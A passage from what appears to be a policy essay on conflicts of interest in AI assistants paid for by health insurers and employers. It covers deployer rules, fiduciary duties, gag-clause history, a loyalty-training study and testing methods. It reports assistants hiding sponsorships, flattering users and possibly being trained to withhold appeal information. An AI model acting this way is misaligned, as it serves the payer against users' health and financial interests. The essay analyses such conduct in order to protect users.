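| Loyalty training | Leaking secrets and falling for manipulation | Tested on small models, but not against a payer |
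| Asking for a comparison | One-sided recommendations | Tested on flight bookings |
| Disclosing the payer and its targets | Misplaced trust | Mixed results in other settings |
| Closed chat logs, and advice kept apart from penalties | Fear of telling the assistant the truth | Proposed |
| Human appeal | Software that misjudges a case | Long used for denials, but not for advice |
| Conflict tests and holdout groups | Bad advice at launch, and later drift | Established methods, with no published use for this purpose |
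| An assistant the user chooses | The payer's control over the assistant | Available, but not compared with payers' assistants |

### What model makers allow

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models to other companies, and both publish rules on how the models should treat deployers and users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, allows deployers to limit what Claude does but not to turn it against users. If a deployer's goals conflict with a user's, Claude should generally follow the deployer. One exception is an instruction that would require "withholding information from [users] in ways that damage their interests."

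Deployers still have a lot of freedom to instruct the assistant. In an example from the January 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather. Claude should assume the airline has a sensible reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays. If a customer asks about the weather, Claude should say it can't discuss it. Deployers get less benefit of the doubt when their instructions could do more harm.

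The insurer could have a sensible reason too. Appeal deadlines vary between plans, and a member given the wrong date could lose the case, so the company may want trained staff to handle these questions. That would justify Claude in not explaining deadlines, but not in acting as if no appeal existed. In 2023, patients in Medicare Advantage plans appealed only about 12 percent of refused requests for care, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part, according to the health research group KFF. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some of those who don't would presumably win too.

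Under these rules, Claude should probably tell the member that she can challenge the decision, that it can't help her do so here, and whom to call. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, whatever the deployer's instructions. That clearly helps a member who asks about appeals. If she asks only what to do next, Claude has to judge whether not mentioning appeals would damage her interests, and it might decide that the letter has already told her enough.

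OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives deployers more freedom. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's, so the model should obey "Do not mention appeals" unless one of OpenAI's rules overrides it. OpenAI forbids anyone to use its models for manipulation or for undermining people's autonomy. This rule might stop an insurer from having its assistant tell thousands of members that a refusal is final, but it is less clear that it forbids leaving out appeals.

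OpenAI also promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other companies to do the same but doesn't require it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override. OpenAI promises never to use its own system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. A member could therefore get stronger protection from ChatGPT than from an insurer's assistant that runs on the same model.

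OpenAI gives deployers this freedom partly because it expects companies that restrict users too much to lose customers to competitors. Competition may protect users of shopping sites, where an annoyed customer can leave. But an employee usually can't change health plans until the next enrollment period, and she has no reason to leave over an option she never heard about.

Neither company says its models always follow the rules. OpenAI's rules already discouraged flattery when its April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter people. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six companies, cites that episode as a reason for outsiders to check whether models follow their makers' rules. In the flight experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 almost never told customers about the sponsorship. That seems to conflict with the spirit of Anthropic's rules, though the company released the model before it published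 the constitution.

The rules also do little about instructions that look harmless, such as "Suggest covered treatments first," which has an obvious business reason. An insurer that finds the rules inconvenient could switch to a model without them.

### Duties of loyalty

The insurer might defend its instruction by showing that members did no worse because of it. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that this kind of defense is inadequate. If a trustee invests a client's money in a business the trustee also profits from, the trustee has breached a duty even if the investment does well, because the client had a right to a decision free of that conflict.

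Lange applies this to companies that run AI assistants. Such a company controls things that matter a great deal to users. Users can't check the company's choices or protect themselves against them, and over weeks or months they come to rely on it. For the relationship to be fiduciary, which means it carries a duty of loyalty, the company must also have undertaken to act for the user. Lange argues that a company can do this through design alone, by building an assistant that seems attentive and concerned, even if it disclaims this in its terms of service. Oscar calls its assistant a personal agent but warns members not to rely on its answers. A court that accepted Lange's argument might give that warning little weight.

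A single question about a deductible probably wouldn't create such a duty, but a year of daily conversations with a diabetes coach might. The duty falls on whoever has the relevant control, and companies that share control share the duty, so an employer that sets a savings target and a vendor that writes the prompt could both be responsible.

Lange sees no conflict of interest in training on feedback that tracks users' benefit. Satisfaction ratings measure that benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. A conflict arises when the company uses measures tied to its own revenue. Lange is mainly concerned with companies that profit from keeping users engaged, but a vendor that loses part of its fee when claims rise has a similar conflict.

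Under fiduciary principles, a company should eliminate a conflict if it can, and otherwise stop it from influencing decisions. If neither is possible, the company should give up the activity. An employer could eliminate its vendor's conflict by paying a flat fee. An insurer can't eliminate its own conflict because it pays the claims, but it could separate the staff who write the assistant's instructions from those responsible for medical costs, record the reason for each instruction, and let outsiders review the results.

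Requiring a company to close its assistant because of a conflict of interest would be hard to justify in many cases. Insurers' assistants answer many questions on which everyone's interests align, and members would lose that help even if the conflict had hurt nobody. The best argument for such a strict rule is that outsiders usually can't tell whether the conflict has hurt anyone.

Lange's duties are a proposal. Critics of earlier plans to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries doubted that anyone could enforce such duties across so many users, and worried that the "fiduciary" label would displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the argument to assistants that people use over long periods and offering it as a complement to regulation. Enforcement would still be difficult, since a single insurer's coach could have millions of regular users.

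Another objection is that a payer should be free to buy a limited service. Nobody expects a salesperson to recommend a rival store. Riedl and Desai discuss an example from OpenAI's rules in which a seller's assistant declines to talk about a competitor's product and offers to describe the seller's own. They contrast this with a shopping agent that is supposed to work for the user but has secret instructions to favor certain sellers.

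An employer could buy an assistant that only finds in-network doctors, just as it can buy a dental plan that doesn't cover braces. The assistant would tell people about this limit and where they can get help with an appeal. I think this answers most of the objection, because a payer can keep its costs down without keeping the limit secret. Disclosure does less for employees who dislike the limit but have no other assistant that can see their plan's records.

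### Company doctors and gag clauses

Company doctors have long faced a similar conflict, which medical ethicists call dual loyalty. In 1949, Kenneth Smith, a doctor at the asbestos company Johns-Manville, advised against telling workers that they had early signs of asbestosis as long as they weren't disabled. He reasoned that the men could live and work in peace while the company continued to benefit from their experience.

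The International Commission on Occupational Health's code of ethics requires company doctors and nurses to be professionally independent. They must explain examination results to the worker, but should tell management only whether the worker is fit for the job and with what limits. The code also advises them to ask for an ethics clause in their contracts.

An employer could put similar terms in its contract for an AI coach. The coach would be free to explain any option or right that matters to the employee, and the vendor would give management no details of the conversations. It is hard to measure how well such codes work for doctors, because the employer still decides whom to hire. But a doctor who breaks the code at least risks losing a professional reputation or a license. The vendor of an AI coach would have to face a comparable penalty.

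In the 1990s, American doctors complained that health maintenance organizations (HMOs), insurers that mostly limit members to a network of doctors, were using contracts to stop them from discussing expensive treatments. Many states banned these gag clauses, and Congress banned them in Medicare and Medicaid managed care in 1997. That year, the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, examined contracts from 529 HMOs. None specifically barred doctors from discussing any appropriate treatment, but about 60 percent had broader clauses, such as bans on disparaging the plan, that some doctors might have read that way.

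The bans may therefore have changed little, or the early ones may already have persuaded HMOs to drop their worst clauses. Either way, HMOs could still pressure doctors by threatening to remove them from the network.

Similarly, some contracts prevented pharmacists from telling customers that a drug would be cheaper without insurance, until Congress banned such clauses in 2018. Karen Van Nuys and colleagues at the University of Southern California estimated that in 2013, customers' copayments exceeded what the insurer paid for the drug in about 23 percent of prescriptions, by an average of $7.69. The federal law lets pharmacists mention the lower price but doesn't require them to. There seems to be little evidence on how much the ban has saved customers.

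These bans help when a professional already wants to speak up. An assistant that has no information about appeals can't tell the member about them, even if no one has forbidden it to. A useful rule would therefore have to require assistants to mention appeals whenever a plan has refused care.

### Training a model to be loyal

Developers can also try to train loyalty into the model. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to act for one party while dealing with another. They wanted the models to withhold facts that the other party could exploit and to resist manipulation such as fake endorsements. In their tests, GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget while negotiating a rental.

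For the first problem, the reward was

*U* − 0.5*L*

where *U* is how well the reply advances the user's task, from 0 to 1, and *L* is the share of the user's secrets that the reply gives away. More damaging secrets count for more, with weights of 1, 2 or 3.

For example, an assistant might be negotiating a hospital bill for a patient who has savings (weight 3), needs to settle this week (weight 2) and has a brother who might help (weight 1). If the reply reveals only the deadline, *L* is 2/6, or about 0.33. If it also does the job perfectly, it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.83. A reply that does the job perfectly but reveals everything scores 0.5. One that reveals nothing but achieves nothing scores 0, so the model can't get a good score just by refusing to talk.

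Huang and colleagues measured *L* by having a second model try to infer the private facts from the reply. A third model rated how much the second had recovered. Training then reinforced replies that scored above their group's average. The table shows how much the models leaked, as a percentage of the weighted total.

| Model | No loyalty instruction | Loyalty instruction | Loyalty training |
|---|---|---|---|
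| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3 | 12.5 | not trained |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | 16.3 | not trained |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0 | 19.3 | 5.6 |
| Marin 8B | 56.6 | 56.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.7 | 54.2 | 19.0 |

The training worked much better than asking for loyalty in the prompt, though the prompt did help Llama a lot. It hardly affected Marin. The trained models did their tasks somewhat better than they had before training. Llama and Qwen kept more than 80 percent of the reduction in leaks when Huang and colleagues tested them against an opponent they hadn't met in training. They didn't appear to protect secrets by lying more often, since false or misleading statements were about as rare as before, at no more than 3.1 percent of replies.

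Training against manipulation had less consistent results. Marin made the right decision in 80 percent of cases after training, up from 52 percent. Qwen improved from 54 to 66 percent with training, but reached 73 percent with a loyalty instruction instead.

In every case the opponent was an outsider, such as a landlord, and it was clear whom the model worked for. These results therefore don't show that a model can keep acting in a member's interest when the insurer tells it not to. An insurer could also use the same method to protect itself, by training its assistant not to reveal anything that would help a member win an appeal.

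Researchers could adapt the method by putting the payer's instructions in the system prompt and rewarding the model when a simulated member finishes the conversation knowing every important option. They would also need to penalize the model for giving false hope, or it might learn to recommend appeals that have no chance of success.

### What users can do, and what they need to know

A member can act without waiting for anyone to retrain the model. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier et al.) found that flight customers could protect themselves with a short request for a comparison of the options. This worked much better than a line in the system prompt telling the model to act only for the customer. A table makes it harder for an assistant to describe one option at length and barely mention another.

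A member with a sore hip could ask for a table of every option, with the cost and waiting time for each, including treatments the plan doesn't cover and ways to challenge the plan's decisions. She could also ask who pays for the assistant and whether there is anything it can't discuss. Nobody appears to have tested such requests on health plan assistants, and an assistant can't list a surgeon or an appeal form that is missing from its records. The people most likely to ask are those who already suspect that something is missing, so an insurer could help other members by showing the table by default.

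Telling users who pays for an assistant would make more of them suspicious when they should be. An honest notice might read: "Your employer pays for this assistant. The company that runs it earns less if medical claims rise by more than 5 percent. The assistant suggests in-network care first." For Lange, the duty of candor also includes telling users about important changes before they take effect and explaining why.

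The evidence for disclosure is mixed. A "Sponsored" label made little difference to which books people chose from a chatbot, but people were harder to persuade on public policy when they knew a chatbot was trying to persuade them. That suggests disclosures should state what the assistant is trying to achieve as well as who funds it. Disclosure by human advisers can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were high. When the advisers had to reveal this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

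### Private conversations and human review

Employees who fear their boss will read the chat may hide things a coach needs to know. To prevent this, the vendor could keep all conversations from the employer and from the insurance staff who set premiums, delete them after a fixed period, and report only how many people use the service, not the topics they discuss.

The evidence that closing the logs would help is indirect. Some customers of the Swiss insurer CSS turned down its walking app because they didn't want to share sensor data. But closed logs make it harder to find out whether the assistant gives bad advice. Lange notes that a company must observe users more closely to detect harms the users can't see, which gives it more power over them. A reasonable compromise might be to let an independent reviewer read a random sample of conversations with the names removed, under a contract that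 bars the reviewer from sharing them with the payer.

Payers could also separate advice from penalties. A sleep coach could help a patient with a leaking mask but play no part in checking how long she used the machine. She could then admit, without risking her coverage, that she had taken the mask off at midnight. This would be less convenient for people who would like the coach to report a completed course and save them the paperwork. The coach could send a record when the user asks, after showing her exactly what it will send.

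No trial seems to have compared assistants with and without this separation. A payer could run one fairly easily by randomly assigning new patients to either version, then comparing what they disclose and how long they keep up the treatment.

When software gets a case wrong, a person should be able to correct it. Patients can already appeal formal denials, and appeals in Medicare Advantage often succeed, but few patients file them. An assistant's suggestion also isn't a formal denial that a patient could appeal. An insurer could add a button that sends the conversation to a nurse or patient advocate whose pay doesn't depend on cutting costs or closing cases quickly.

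### Testing before and after launch

A payer can run the kind of conflict test described earlier before members use the assistant, and delay the launch if the assistant leaves out important options too often. If the assistant mentions a valid appeal in all 300 test cases, its true omission rate in similar cases is probably below about 1 percent. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that puts the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval at 3/*n* when *n* tests produce no failures.

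The word "similar" is the weak point, because members ask vaguer questions than testers do. The test also has to cover the insurer's prompt, directory and documents.

Companies already test whether models follow written rules. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios for its Model Spec and reports that its newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. But a company can ignore its own testers' warnings, as OpenAI did with a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. Lange proposes outside reviewers who have no commercial ties to the company, can see its data and can publish what they find. An insurer could also let such reviewers block a launch.

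A *holdout group* can detect drift that builds up through changes after launch, which a test before launch can't. The insurer would choose a small share of members at random and give them a version of the assistant without financial instructions or cost targets. Both groups would get the same corrections to medical and plan information. If the two versions then behave more and more differently, the insurer's financial instructions or cost targets are the likely cause.

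Suppose an insurer has a million members and keeps 50,000 of them in the holdout group. In a year, 1.0 percent of the holdout group files an appeal, compared with 0.8 percent of everyone else. That gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With 100,000 members and a holdout group of 5,000, the same gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. Small employers would have to pool their results, perhaps through a vendor that serves many of them.

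Fewer appeals could also mean that the main assistant had fixed paperwork errors before they led to denials, so the insurer would need to compare members' treatment and health as well. Holdout groups are routine in online marketing, but no insurer appears to have published results from using one to check its assistant's loyalty. An insurer that found a problem might not want to publish it, which is a good reason to let an outside reviewer hold the data.

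### An assistant the user chooses

The payer could also give up control of the assistant. An employer could offer each employee $20 a month for an assistant of their choice, without learning which one they picked or what they asked it. The assistant's provider would then lose a customer if the employee was unhappy, and would have no direct reason to care about the employer's medical costs.

A company that depends on subscriptions, though, has its own interest in keeping people coming back, which is the conflict that worries Lange most. OpenAI has committed to optimizing its models' answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent that doesn't benefit them, but users mostly have to trust that it does. They would also usually lose HIPAA's protection for any medical history they typed in.

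The biggest practical problem is that an outside assistant lacks the plan's records, so it couldn't tell the member with the sore hip whether her appeal deadline had passed or what the scan would cost. Insurers could solve much of this by letting members send their plan documents and claims to their preferred assistant, much as Oscar already lets new members import their hospital records.
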